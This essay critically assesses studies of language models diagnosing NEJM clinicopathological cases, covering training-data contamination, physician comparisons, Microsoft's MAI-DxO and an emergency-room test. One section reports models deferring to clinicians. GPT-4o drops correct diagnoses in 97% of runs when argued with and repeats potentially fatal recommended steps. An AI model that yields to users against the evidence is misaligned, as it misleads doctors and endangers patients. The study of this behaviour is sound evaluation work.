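Training on a published case can improve a model's diagnosis even if the model cannot recite the case. Training adjusts a model so that it predicts its training text a little better. If one passage connects a student's taxidermy hobby and swollen hand with *Erysipelothrix*, the model may become slightly more likely to name that bacterium when given similar facts. Such a small change can affect the Bond score, which rises to 5 if the correct diagnosis moves from just off the list to seventh place.

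Some of what a model gains from seeing published cases is ordinary learning. Doctors read the journal too, and knowing that people catch *Erysipelothrix* from animals is useful with the next patient. A test on published cases can't easily separate that kind of knowledge from recognition of one particular student's case, which doesn't help with other patients.

o1-preview clearly had not memorized the whole series. Its first diagnosis was wrong in 68 of the 143 cases, and only 34 cases came out after the cutoff, so it must have been wrong on at least 34 of the older ones. In the *Erysipelothrix* case it put anthrax first, which is hard to square with remembering the answer. The later model o3 did far worse when Buckley and colleagues gave it only the first episode of a case, whereas a model that recognized most of the cases would have needed less of the story.

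### The before-and-after check

Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview's list included the exact diagnosis in 79.8% of cases from before the cutoff and 73.5% of cases from after it (P = 0.59).

The main text does not give the counts, but the only ones that fit both percentages and the overall total of 112 successes are 87 of 109 older cases and 25 of 34 newer ones. A chi-squared test on those counts, with a continuity correction, gives the published P value. The group sizes are also roughly in proportion to the periods they cover, 34 months for the older cases and 11 for the newer ones.

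A P value that high does not show that the cutoff made no difference. A confidence interval is more informative:

difference = 0.798 − 0.735 = 0.063

standard error = √(0.798 × 0.202 / 109 + 0.735 × 0.265 / 34) ≈ 0.085

95% interval = 0.063 ± 1.96 × 0.085, or about −0.10 to 0.23

The data are therefore compatible with anything from the model doing 10 points better on newer cases to it doing 23 points better on older ones. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the 34 newer cases, so adding more old cases would barely narrow the range.

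o1-preview got 87 of the 109 older cases right (80%). Its drop on the newer cases would have been statistically significant only if it had got 20 or fewer of the 34 right (59%). A study of this size would detect a true drop from 80% to 70% less than one time in five, and a drop to 60% only a little more than half the time.

Three other problems make the comparison harder to interpret:

- The mix of diseases may have changed. GPT-4 did much better on cancers than on infections, so a few more infections after October 2023 could lower a model's score without any help from memory. A few more cancers could hide a real effect.
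- Cases from just before the cutoff had little time to spread online. If o1-preview had seen few of them, the older group is partly clean and the gap understates the effect of memory.
- Developers often continue training a model after the main stage, sometimes on newer text. The newer group may not be perfectly clean either.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, took the check as a sign that contamination is unlikely, though he added that it "cannot be completely ruled out." This seems too optimistic, because some answers were quite likely in the training data, and the check only tests whether they made a visible difference. In the same piece, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London objected that the training data is a trade secret, so outsiders can't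 audit it.

The 73.5% on newer cases is the best available figure with little risk of contamination. It is based on 34 cases, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 56% to 87%.

### GPT-4 had less chance to see the cases

The comparison between 88.6% and 72.9% may also favor o1-preview, because more of the 70 shared cases could have been in its training data. All of them date from 2021 and 2022, before o1-preview's cutoff. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, and Kanjee and colleagues chose recent cases for that reason. If the 70 cases were spread evenly over the two years, about 44 of them came out after September 2021.

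The three cases that Brodeur and colleagues chose to show o1-preview succeeding where GPT-4 failed very probably all belong to this group, because cases 36-2021 and 37-2021 came near the end of the 2021 series and case 26-2022 came later. Examples from 2024 would be more persuasive.

None of this shows that memory produced o1-preview's lead, and the percentages still correctly record how the two sets of lists scored. But the asymmetry weakens the inference that the model reasons better by that margin.

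If publication before the cutoff raised o1-preview's success rate by the observed 6 percentage points, that would account for about four of the 70 cases. Its lead would shrink from 11 cases to seven, or from 16 percentage points to 10, and P would rise from 0.015 to about 0.10 on the reconstructed case counts. At the top of the confidence interval, 23 points, memory could account for the entire lead, and at the bottom it would account for none. These estimates are rough because the 6-point gap is in exact diagnoses, while the lead also counts near misses.

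Using only o1-preview's newer cases makes the comparison with GPT-4 cleaner. o1-preview included the exact diagnosis in 73.5% of them, while GPT-4 included it in 64% of its 70 cases, most of which were also new to it. o1-preview's lead is about 9 points, with an interval from 9 points behind to 28 ahead. This is weak evidence because the two sets of cases differ, but it is consistent with a real improvement that may be smaller than the headline result suggests.

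GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, has the same reported cutoff as o1-preview. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, it listed the right diagnosis 56.6% of the time on 61 cases, all published after that date. o1-preview did considerably better on the post-cutoff cases it was given, though the cases and the number of diagnoses allowed differed.

#### The cases nobody had published

The *Science* study included six unpublished diagnostic cases, which their owners had kept private to prevent memorization. On these cases, o1-preview's median score was 97% and GPT-4's was 92%. The estimated difference was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from −19 to 28.

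allenlimd points out that o1-preview had no significant advantage in this experiment. That is what one would expect if its lead elsewhere came from memory. But it is also what one would expect from six cases on which GPT-4 had already scored 92%, since there was almost no room to do better. The interval easily includes a lead as large as the one on the 70 published cases. The experiment does show that o1-preview could score very well on cases it had not read, although the points covered its supporting arguments and next steps as well as the diagnosis.

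### Checks on other models

Google's researchers were in a better position to look for contamination, because they had access to their own model's training text. McDuff and colleagues had used no NEJM case reports when they adapted AMIE to medicine, but the underlying model might have met some in its original training. They therefore divided their cases by whether they overlapped with that text:

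| | No overlap (56 cases) | Partial overlap (249 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE, right diagnosis first | 35.4% | 29.9% |
| AMIE, right diagnosis in top ten | 55.4% | 61.4% |
| Unaided doctors, right diagnosis first | 13.8% | 14.9% |
| Unaided doctors, right diagnosis on the list | 34.6% | 33.1% |

The main text does not define "overlap," and a short shared passage may have been enough to count. The groups add up to 305 cases instead of 302, and the percentages in the first column fit 65 cases better than 56. The results are therefore approximate, but they suggest that at least part of the text of most of these cases was in a large training set.

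AMIE's lists included the right diagnosis 6 points more often on the overlapping cases, almost the same gap as for o1-preview. The interval is again wide, from about 8 points less often to 20 points more often. But AMIE ranked the right diagnosis first less often on the overlapping cases, where memory should have helped too. Chance could reasonably explain both differences.

This check is more useful than the one for o1-preview because it includes doctors' scores. The doctors did about equally well on both groups of cases, so neither group was obviously harder. AMIE stayed about 21 points ahead of the doctors on the cases with no overlap, so familiarity with the text can't explain most of its lead.

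Lopez and colleagues also compared older and newer cases, splitting their 61 at each model's reported training cutoff. They could do this for 17 settings of five models. On average, the models working alone scored 0.8 points higher on cases from after the cutoff. GPT-5, set to high reasoning, included the right diagnosis in 83.7% of its answers on the 39 newer cases. A model can evidently reach a score like o1-preview's without having read the published answers, though Lopez and colleagues had first removed cases that could not be diagnosed from the opening presentation.

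Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an exception to the average. It did worse on newer cases at all four settings, by 3 to 9 points. Google's Gemini 3 models, which have the same cutoff and so the same split between older and newer cases, did 4 to 7 points better on the newer ones, so the newer cases were probably not harder in general. When the researchers added a doctor's misleading opinion, Sonnet's drop grew to between 14 and 17 points. That would make sense if having memorized a case made the misleading opinion less likely to change Sonnet's answer, a possibility Lopez and colleagues raise.

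Lopez and colleagues write that no model had a significant advantage on older cases, yet their table marks as significant two of Sonnet's results without a doctor's opinion and all four with misleading advice. The table's P values for the models working alone are close to those obtained by treating all 1,220 runs as independent. The runs aren't independent, because 20 runs of one case mostly repeat the same success or failure. With only 31 older and 30 newer cases, a 9-point gap could easily be due to chance. Sonnet's results justify a closer look at that model, but they don't establish that it remembered the cases.

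### What would settle it

OpenAI could search o1-preview's training data for the 143 cases and for pages that discuss them. Researchers could then compare the model's scores on the cases found there with its scores on the rest. A search for exact wording would miss paraphrases, so OpenAI would need to search for each diagnosis together with distinctive details of the patient.

A study would need about 290 cases on each side of the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70%. The journal would take about seven years to publish the 290 needed after the cutoff.

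Testing GPT-4 on the 34 newer cases would have been quicker. If the researchers had used an early version of GPT-4, the cases would have been newer than both models' training data. Thirty-four cases are too few to measure o1-preview's lead precisely, but they could have shown whether it disappeared. Researchers could also change a few decisive details in an old case so that a different disease fits best. A model that still gave the published answer would probably be relying on memory.

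Carneiro argues that only a prospective study, testing the model on cases as they arise, would avoid this problem. The NEJM could arrange this by giving researchers each case before publication. With a hundred such cases, researchers could measure a success rate of around 80% to within about 8 points. At forty cases a year, collecting them would take two and a half years. The NEJM did something similar when it printed Dr. CaBot's discussion alongside the case, so the system could not have learned the answer from the published version.

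## Did it do better than doctors on the same cases?

o1-preview did far better than a group of general internists on 101 of the published cases. Nobody has shown that it would beat the specialists a hospital consults about such patients, because the comparison included none.

Brodeur and colleagues report in a single sentence of their main text that o1-preview beat a physician baseline in both top-1 and top-10 accuracy. The scores are in the supplement. allenlimd quotes o1-preview's scores as 66.3% and 81.2% (67 and 82 of the 101 cases), but doesn't quote the doctors'. The doctors' results on a larger set of cases are public and show roughly how big the gap must be. The CPC baseline comes from a study of 20 physicians. The paper's abstract mentions "a baseline of hundreds of physicians," but most of them took part in the other experiments.

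### Where the doctors' scores come from

McDuff and colleagues recruited the 20 doctors for their test of AMIE, the Google model. All were board-certified in internal medicine in the United States, with 3 to 32 years of experience and a median of 9. The researchers paired doctors with similar experience and gave each of the ten pairs about 30 of the 302 cases.

Both doctors in a pair read every case in their share. Each began by listing three to ten diagnoses without help. One, chosen at random for each case, then revised the list using internet search and other ordinary references, while the other could also use AMIE.

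| | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |
| o1-preview (101 of the cases) | 66.3% | 81.2% |

The 33.6% is an average of two sets of unaided lists. Based on the diagnoses that doctors gained and lost when they revised, the search group started at about 36% and the AMIE group at about 31%. These were the same doctors on the same cases, before any help, so the baseline can move by about five points through chance alone. From these starting points, search added about 8 points and AMIE about 21, a bigger difference than the one between the final scores.

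McDuff and colleagues used 36 cases from 2021, 39 from 2022 and 26 from 2023. These add up to 101, so the shared set is almost certainly every case in their study from 2021 onward.

The main text of the *Science* article does not specify whether its baseline is the doctors' unaided lists or their lists after searching. Buckley and colleagues, whose team shares several members with the *Science* study, compared o3 with the doctors who had used search, which is the harder standard. Those doctors listed the right diagnosis in about 134 of the 302 cases. To match o1-preview's 82 on the 101 shared cases, they would have needed 82 of their 134 correct diagnoses to be in that set, leaving only 52 in the other 201 cases, or 26%. The newer cases would have to be much easier than the older ones, and nothing in the published results suggests that.

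If the doctors did about as well on the 101 cases as on the full set, o1-preview led the search group by about 42 percentage points on the first diagnosis and 37 on the whole list.

### How fair was the contest?

The doctors were not trying as hard as they might for a real patient. They spent an average of about seven minutes using search to revise each list, and their pay did not depend on getting the answer right. o1-preview was not limited in a comparable way. According to allenlimd, the study's runs allowed the model up to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) of output, far more than a list of diagnoses needs.

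The order of the tasks may also have held the doctors back. In interviews after the study, doctors tended to stick to the diagnoses they had first written down, and McDuff and colleagues think the two-stage design may have made this worse. They offer this to explain why doctors with AMIE did worse than AMIE alone, but it could equally apply to doctors using search. A doctor who had looked things up from the start might have produced a better list.

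Some of the 302 cases were also outside the doctors' field, including 42 in neurology, 33 in pediatrics and 10 in psychiatry. The unaided internists, who mainly treat adults, ranked the right diagnosis first in only 6.1% of the pediatric cases and listed it in 22.7%.

But leaving those cases out would barely change the result. On the 159 internal medicine cases, the unaided doctors ranked the right diagnosis first 15.5% of the time and listed it 34.6% of the time, almost the same as their overall scores. Many published internal medicine cases belong to a subspecialty, so even these fell outside some doctors' expertise.

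Longer lists can't explain the gap either. The doctors listed about seven diagnoses on average after searching, while o1-preview had no limit. But o1-preview's first diagnosis alone was correct in 66.3% of the cases, and the doctors' full lists included the correct diagnosis in only 44.5%. Across all 143 cases, o1-preview's first diagnosis was correct 52% of the time, which is still above the doctors' 44.5%.

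A more serious concern is that o1-preview may have seen the cases in training. The latest case in the AMIE study appeared on 10 August 2023, so all 101 cases were public, with their answers, before the model's training cutoff. The comparison with doctors therefore can't be limited to cases published after the cutoff.

The best available check on whether memory explains the lead is the 34 cases published after the training cutoff. o1-preview's lists included the exact diagnosis in 73.5% of them. No doctors' scores exist for those cases, but doctors using search scored 29 points lower on a different set. Memory could explain the whole lead only if it helped much more than the before-and-after comparison suggests. The doctors could have found answers too, since their cases were already online and they were free to search, but their scores suggest they seldom did.

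#### The pictures and tables

The doctors had more information in one respect. Their version of each case included the scans and laboratory tables from the patient's admission, but not later imaging, biopsy results or the expert discussion. AMIE received only the written history, typically about 1,000 words, and o1-preview also worked from text alone.

It is hard to say how much the pictures helped. A general internist may learn less from a scan than from a radiologist's sentence about it. If o1-preview's text included the radiologist's report, as GPT-4's had in the 2023 study, it may have received the findings in a more useful form.

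#### The markers

Kanjee and Rodman marked o1-preview's lists in the main test, and they probably knew that all of them came from an AI. Different people marked the doctors' lists. The 19 specialists who did so for McDuff and colleagues did not know that some of the lists they were marking might come from an AI.

The *Science* article's main text does not say whether anyone marked the doctors' lists again for the 101-case comparison. This would have been possible, because McDuff and colleagues released the lists with their article.

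Someone probably re-marked o1-preview's answers, because its top-1 figure of 66.3% here is hard to reconcile with its 52% on all 143 cases. The inclusion figures are consistent, since they imply 30 successes in the other 42 cases (71%). The comparison is fairer than it looks if the same people also marked the doctors' lists by the same rule, but less fair if they re-marked only o1-preview's.

GPT-4's lists allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of marker matters. McDuff and colleagues had a language model mark both AMIE's and GPT-4's lists on the 70 cases from the 2023 study, and by its marking the two models' first diagnoses were right about equally often. The physicians in the 2023 study had counted GPT-4's first diagnosis as right in 39% of those cases, whereas the specialists counted AMIE's as right in 29.2% of all 302. The ten-point difference could come from more lenient marking,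 easier cases or both. Even if lenient marking caused all of it, that would explain only part of o1-preview's lead on the first diagnosis, which is 42 points using the 66.3% figure and 28 points using the 52% figure.

allenlimd objects that most of the study's experiments compare the model with doctors "scored on different cases, by different graders, in earlier publications." For the CPCs, the first part is wrong, because the cases were the same. The second part may well be right. In the expert reactions that the Science Media Centre collected, Aldo Faisal called the study's evaluation exemplary, citing its many physician baselines and blinded comparisons. That praise fits the emergency-room experiment, in which doctors and models faced the same blinded raters, better than it fits the CPC test.

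None of these problems seems large enough to reverse the result. o1-preview was very probably better than these doctors at naming the disease in a written NEJM case. But its lead would probably be smaller than 40 points against doctors with more time, on cases that weren't in its training data.

### An earlier comparison with journal readers

Researchers had claimed before that a model outperformed human readers. Eriksen, Möller and Ryg (2023), in *Use of GPT-4 to diagnose complex clinical cases*, tested GPT-4 on 38 case challenges that had appeared online, each with a reader poll offering six possible diagnoses. Readers had cast 248,614 votes, according to Hagen in *GPT-4 outperformed 99.98% of simulated human readers in diagnosing complex clinical cases*. GPT-4 chose the right answer in an average of 21.8 cases (57%) over five attempts, compared with 13.7 (36%) for readers.

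The poll tests a different skill from the CPC test. Poll readers only have to recognize the right disease among six, where guessing would score 17%, while the doctor or model in a CPC has to think of the disease without a list. The format makes a large difference to models as well. *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* reports that o1 stayed above 90% accuracy in every specialty on clinical case challenge questions, while o1-preview's first answer on the CPCs was right about half the time.

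No one knows who the voters were, either. They could have been professors, students or people clicking out of curiosity, and a wrong vote had no consequences for them. The 36% measures the journal's online audience, which may be quite different from a group of practicing doctors.

The claim that GPT-4 beat 99.98% of readers needs even more care, because those readers were simulated. The researchers had vote totals for each case but could not follow one person from case to case, so they generated 10,000 artificial readers from the totals. If they drew each answer independently, the artificial readers would all have had the same underlying ability and differed only by luck:

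standard deviation ≤ √(38 × 0.36 × 0.64) ≈ 3.0 cases

GPT-4's score was about eight cases above the average, so almost no simulated reader could reach it. But real readers differ in skill, and an excellent diagnostician would be right on many of the cases. Eriksen and colleagues also tried the opposite extreme, giving the correct answers to the same readers as far as the totals allowed, and GPT-4 then beat 72% of them. The true figure lies somewhere between the two results, so a good many readers may have been better than GPT-4.

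### Generalists and specialists

A similar limit applies to the 20 internists. Their 24% is an average, and the best of them may have been far above it, but each saw only about 30 cases, too few to measure any one doctor precisely. Also, a patient with a baffling illness at a large hospital rarely depends on one generalist, who can call a specialist.

Specialist knowledge does help with rare diseases. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians at one institution worked through five cases of rare blood disease. Attending physicians from other fields scored significantly lower than attending hematologists, and the gap with consultant hematologists was wider. After the doctors saw a language model's suggestions, the differences between groups were no longer significant, but with seven doctors in each group, a real difference could easily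 go undetected.

For the CPCs, the natural expert to compare with o1-preview is the discussant. In the Internist-1 test by Miller and colleagues, the discussants got 81% of the major diagnoses right. That figure counted definite conclusions, so the closest one for o1-preview is the 52% of cases in which its first diagnosis was correct. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because the Internist-1 cases date from 1969 and the sample was tiny. They are still a good reason not to assume that a model that beats general internists would also beat the discussants.

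Discussants also considered a much wider range of diagnoses than the doctors in the AMIE study, though they raised some diseases only to teach why they didn't fit. Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues counted an average of 16.8 diagnoses in the discussants' published reasoning, while an unaided internist in the AMIE study typically wrote down six. Of all the diagnoses that either GPT-4 or the discussant named, about a fifth appeared on both lists.

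Experts sometimes get these cases wrong too. Mass General describes its guest physicians only as "frequently correct." In 1978, the NEJM printed a misdiagnosis by Arnold Relman, a longtime editor of the journal, and the Russell Museum notes that the right answer had never occurred to him. A list of possible diagnoses from a model might have helped him, even if the model was a worse diagnostician overall.

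The blinded readers who preferred Dr. CaBot's discussions to the experts' judged the quality of the argument, not the number of correct diagnoses. McDuff and colleagues unintentionally came closer to a real test. Their 19 specialists covered every case, each writing lists of diagnoses for cases in their own field, but only after reading the full report, which included the answer. If they had written the lists before seeing the answer, the study would have shown how specialists in the relevant field compare with AMIE and the internists.

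Researchers could still get much of this from the journal, which printed an expert discussant's reasoning alongside the answer for each of the 143 cases. Physicians could extract each discussant's list of possible diagnoses and leading diagnosis, mix them with o1-preview's in a common format, and score both by the same rule. The discussants would keep some advantages, including the images and time to prepare, but this would compare o1-preview with the people the cases were meant to challenge.

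## Does a high score on these cases carry over to diagnosing patients?

It carries over in part. When Brodeur and colleagues tested the full o1 model on ordinary emergency-room records, it was more accurate than two physicians, but by a much smaller margin than on published cases. The study did not test whether patients would be better off.

### What the write-up does for the solver

In a published case, doctors have already gathered and organized the facts. Reese and colleagues estimate that writing up such a case from ordinary notes, laboratory results and scans would take "many hours if not days." A doctor who had done that for a patient would already have done much of the diagnostic work.

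The series also guarantees that there is something to find, and usually something unusual. The prompt told the model that the text came from a clinicopathological conference, and that changes which diagnosis is the best guess:

odds after the findings = odds before the findings × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the findings are in people with the disease than in people without it. For a made-up rare disease with a ratio of 50, if one in 20 similar journal cases is this disease, the findings raise its probability from 5% to 72%, and a good solver should rank it first. In a clinic where one in 2,000 similar patients has it, the same findings raise its probability to only 2.4%, so a solver that still ranked it first would nearly always be wrong.

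A model might adjust if the prompt described an ordinary clinic instead, but the CPC test can't show whether it would. The test also can't show how often a model diagnoses disease in healthy people, because the series has no healthy patients.

### Making the solver ask for the facts

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 NEJM cases from 2017 to 2025 into step-by-step encounters in which the solver has to gather much of the information itself. The solver starts with two or three sentences about the patient, for example, that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever, low blood oxygen and shadows on his lung scan. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis.

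A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case and releases a finding only when the solver makes a specific request for it. Asking for "blood work" is not enough. If the published case lacks a requested result, the Gatekeeper invents one consistent with the case, because in early trials solvers could infer from the answer "not available" that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and questioned eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

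OpenAI's o3 marked the final answers on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. A 4 meant the solver named the core disease but missed a detail that would hardly change the treatment. Physicians checked 112 of these marks and disagreed with five, most of which they thought were too strict.

| Solver | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians (56 cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
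| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several runs combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) is a Microsoft system in which one language model plays five doctors who debate each step. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, the second picks tests to distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency.

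This arrangement improved o3's accuracy by only about 3 percentage points unless several runs were combined, but it saved a lot of money. Weaker models gained more, and the average improvement across models was 11 points.

One patient, in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 pursued antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and gave a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons within reach of a hospital patient, asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and diagnosed him correctly for $795.

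#### The physicians' 20%

Seventeen of the 21 physicians worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience across the group. Nori and colleagues barred them from search engines, language models and all other online medical sources, partly because a search could have turned up the published case. The physicians had no time limit but were told to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

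We can infer little from this about how doctors would do with such a patient in practice, where they would look things up, ask colleagues and refer the patient to a specialist. But even the best of the 21 doctors got only 41% right, less than GPT-4o, so the restrictions probably don't account for the whole gap.

#### Why o3 did better with less to start from

o3 got 78.6% right with a single answer. On CPC-Bench, where it received the whole presentation at once, its first diagnosis was right in only 60% of cases. It would be odd if having to ask for the facts made diagnosis easier.

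The most likely explanation is that in the step-by-step version, a solver that suspects the right disease can order the decisive test and read the result, whereas the usual CPC text leaves that test out. More lenient marking may also have helped, and the cases were not all the same.

So the format replaces one kind of help with another. Still, o3 found the facts it needed from a very short opening, which answers, at least for that model, the objection that language models can diagnose only when someone else has chosen the facts.

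Some of the artificiality remains. The Gatekeeper's answers are in clinical language and free of memory lapses, misunderstandings and lies, whereas a real patient might well deny drinking hand sanitizer. Questions are also very cheap, because any number asked in a row counts as one $300 visit. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates leave out pain, risk and waiting time.

#### The peer-reviewed version

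*Science* published the finished study on 22 October 2026. MAI-DxO got 83% of the complex cases right, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials, according to WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). Physicians without reference materials got 22% right, according to a Korean report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

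The system's score is about the same as in the 2025 preprint, but its advantage over doctors has fallen from nearly four times their accuracy to a little over twice. The doctors had previously been barred from using references, and they scored 14 points higher once they could use textbooks and internet search.

The physicians were still generalists. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that specialists or teams would normally handle such cases, and that the comparison included neither. It adds that much of the improvement in diagnosis came from better underlying models, which Microsoft's orchestration then amplified. This fits the small accuracy gain o3 showed in the preprint.

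### Narrative or a bare list of findings?

A good case report reads like a story, and models learn from prose, so the wording might help a model diagnose the case. To test this, Reese and colleagues also gave GPT-4 their 75 NEJM cases as lists of findings. They used software to pick out each patient's abnormalities and convert them into standard terms. They then used a template to list the findings for each period of the illness, for example that three months before admission the patient had an enlarged spleen and gallstones but no shortness of breath.

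GPT-4 included the right diagnosis in 29 cases when it read the original narratives, but in only eight when it read the lists. This drop doesn't show how much GPT-4 depended on good writing, because the lists also left out much of the content, including treatments, family history and many laboratory results, and their time periods were in random order.

The researchers then put the periods in order and added the missing history and treatments by hand. They ran this test on the newer, less accurate version of GPT-4, which got 16 cases right from the narratives, eight from the ordered lists and ten from the ordered lists with the added information. It ranked the right diagnosis first in 10.6% of cases with the narratives, and in the same share with the fuller lists.

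The remaining difference of six cases could be due to style, facts that were still missing, or chance. Reese and colleagues say they can't separate the first two. Their experiment is better evidence that leaving out facts hurts performance than that plain wording does.

They also argued that a hospital could not send its own notes to an outside model without breaking privacy rules, so bare lists were the realistic test. That argument is weaker now, because Brodeur and colleagues gave o1 text from real records in the emergency-room experiment, using a private connection to Microsoft's cloud service.

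### The effect of a doctor's opinion

In the CPC test, o1-preview worked alone. A doctor who consults a model will often already suspect a diagnosis and may include it in the prompt. Lopez and colleagues tested the effect of including it, using 61 NEJM cases and 21 versions of eight models, not including o1-preview.

Each model first diagnosed the case alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and proposed next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis. When the list came from an expert and contained the right answer, the models included that answer 20.4 percentage points more often. Part of this gain must come from copying, since the models had been given the answer.

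When the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, but the drop varied widely by model and setting. It was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, about 10 for GPT-5 with no reasoning, between 2 and 4 for GPT-5 at its higher reasoning settings, and essentially zero for Gemini 3 Pro. A hospital could therefore avoid much of this problem by choosing the right model and settings.

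The misleading clinicians also recommended harmful next steps, which physicians had graded by how badly they could hurt the patient. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs, and GPT-5 at high reasoning repeated 25.9%. These percentages imply only 27 such steps, so GPT-5 repeated seven. Keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of a model's runs cut the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. The same filter kept 73.1% of the expert clinicians' helpful steps.

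#### When the doctor argues back

The researchers also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o switched to the right diagnosis in 100% of the runs where it had been wrong, but it also abandoned the right one in 97% of the runs where it had been right. GPT-5 with reasoning abandoned a right diagnosis only 6 to 7% of the time, but accepted a correction only about 27% of the time.

A CPC score doesn't measure how readily a model agrees with a doctor. If GPT-4o agrees with everything, a doctor can't learn much from its agreement. Doctors can't often persuade GPT-5, even with a good argument.

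Telling the model that the clinician was not confident is an easy partial remedy. It restored the accuracy that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost to misleading opinions, and it did not reduce the benefit of expert ones. Lopez and colleagues also suggest asking easily swayed models for a list of diagnoses before giving them the doctor's opinion.

Researchers wrote the misleading opinions for this experiment, so the size of the effect in a hospital depends on how often doctors are wrong and how they express it. The effect is probably real, though. GPT-4o also moved toward the clinicians' lists in a separate set of clinician–AI collaborations. The share of its lists that had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

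### The emergency-room experiment

Brodeur and colleagues randomly sampled patients who came to the Beth Israel Deaconess emergency room during two weeks and were admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of them. Two internal medicine physicians, o1 and GPT-4o read text from each patient's record at three points: triage, the emergency doctor's evaluation, and admission. Each could list up to five diagnoses, and the marking was blinded. At triage, o1 included the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. In the same order, the figures were 72.4%, 61.8% and 52.6% after the emergency doctor's evaluation, and 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7% at admission.

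This deals with several weaknesses of the CPC test. Nobody had polished the notes for teaching, and the cases were taken as they arrived rather than picked by an editor. The records were private, so o1 is very unlikely to have trained on them. The physicians answered the same cases under the same limit, and the same people marked everyone's lists.

The experiment also gives the best indication of how much the model's lead shrinks with ordinary patients. On the 101 shared CPCs, o1-preview probably led doctors who used search by about 37 percentage points when every diagnosis on the list counted. At triage, o1 led the two physicians by 12 and 17 percentage points, and at admission by 3 and 12. Its lead over the better physician fell from nine patients at triage to two at admission.

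The models, doctors and scoring all differed between the two tests, so the comparison is loose. But the smaller gap on emergency patients seems to come from the physicians, who did far better than internists had done on CPCs. The model showed no similar improvement. Doctors see pneumonia and heart failure every week, unlike *Erysipelothrix* infections, which many will never encounter.

MAI-DxO's lead over physicians was also smaller on emergency cases, at 33 points compared with 47 on the NEJM cases. 박 reports emergency scores of 80% for MAI-DxO and 47% for physicians. Those cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of emergency visits, also from Beth Israel Deaconess. Begeek's *DxO : l'IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) adds that the orchestration itself brought only limited gains in emergencies. Both results favor AI, but they come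 from the same hospital.

#### What it leaves open

The o1 experiment included only patients ill enough for the hospital to admit. Most emergency departments send many people home, and part of a doctor's skill is recognizing who can safely go. A model that suspected serious disease in everyone would lose few points in this experiment but could cause a lot of unnecessary testing in practice.

The notes also contained other people's conclusions. The triage data included a presumptive diagnosis, and the admission notes included the admitting doctors' assessment and plan, so at admission o1 and the two physicians were partly judging a colleague's answer. They all read the same notes, so this didn't give o1 an unfair advantage, but the 81.6% doesn't measure how well o1 could diagnose a patient nobody had assessed. The triage figure comes closer, though a nurse had already talked to the patient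 and decided what to write down.

Neither physician in the comparison had examined the patients, and both were internists, not emergency specialists. Brodeur and colleagues did not score the treating doctors, who could see and question the patients and might have done better than either physician.

### What the authors and other experts concluded

Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency-room experiment a proof of concept. They point out that emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go, and that the exact diagnosis often matters less. They also stress that the whole study used only text. A doctor can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, but the model gets this information only if someone has written it down. They also note that the study covered a narrow range of specialties and that most experiments tested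 the model without a doctor using it.

In the editor's summary in *Science*, Yevgeniya Nusinovich wrote that the results suggest "potential utility for clinical care." That is a fair reading and much more modest than "superhuman." *Science* also printed a Perspective by Hopkins and Cornelisse with the article.

The outside experts who commented through the Science Media Centre mostly praised the study and warned against using the model on patients yet. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist at the University of Edinburgh, said such systems were "starting to look like useful second-opinion tools." He wants to see evidence that they reduce harm and avoid unnecessary tests. Harrison declared that he edits the journal *NEJM AI* alongside the study's senior authors.

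Gustavo Carneiro thought the paper excellent but objected to the press release's claim that AI had "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions." The model gave second opinions on patients the hospital had already treated and made no decisions itself. Joseph Alderman, an anesthetist and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, said that diagnosis from written information is a small part of most doctors' work, which also includes examining and comforting people.

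Aldo Faisal argued that we can learn little from results in Boston about an elderly patient with a head injury in London. The concern is reasonable for a study with one hospital, though Faisal leads a project to build a European medical model and presented it as the remedy. Faisal also warned that a model's wrong answers are more dangerous when they are more fluent, and noted that the study did not measure this.

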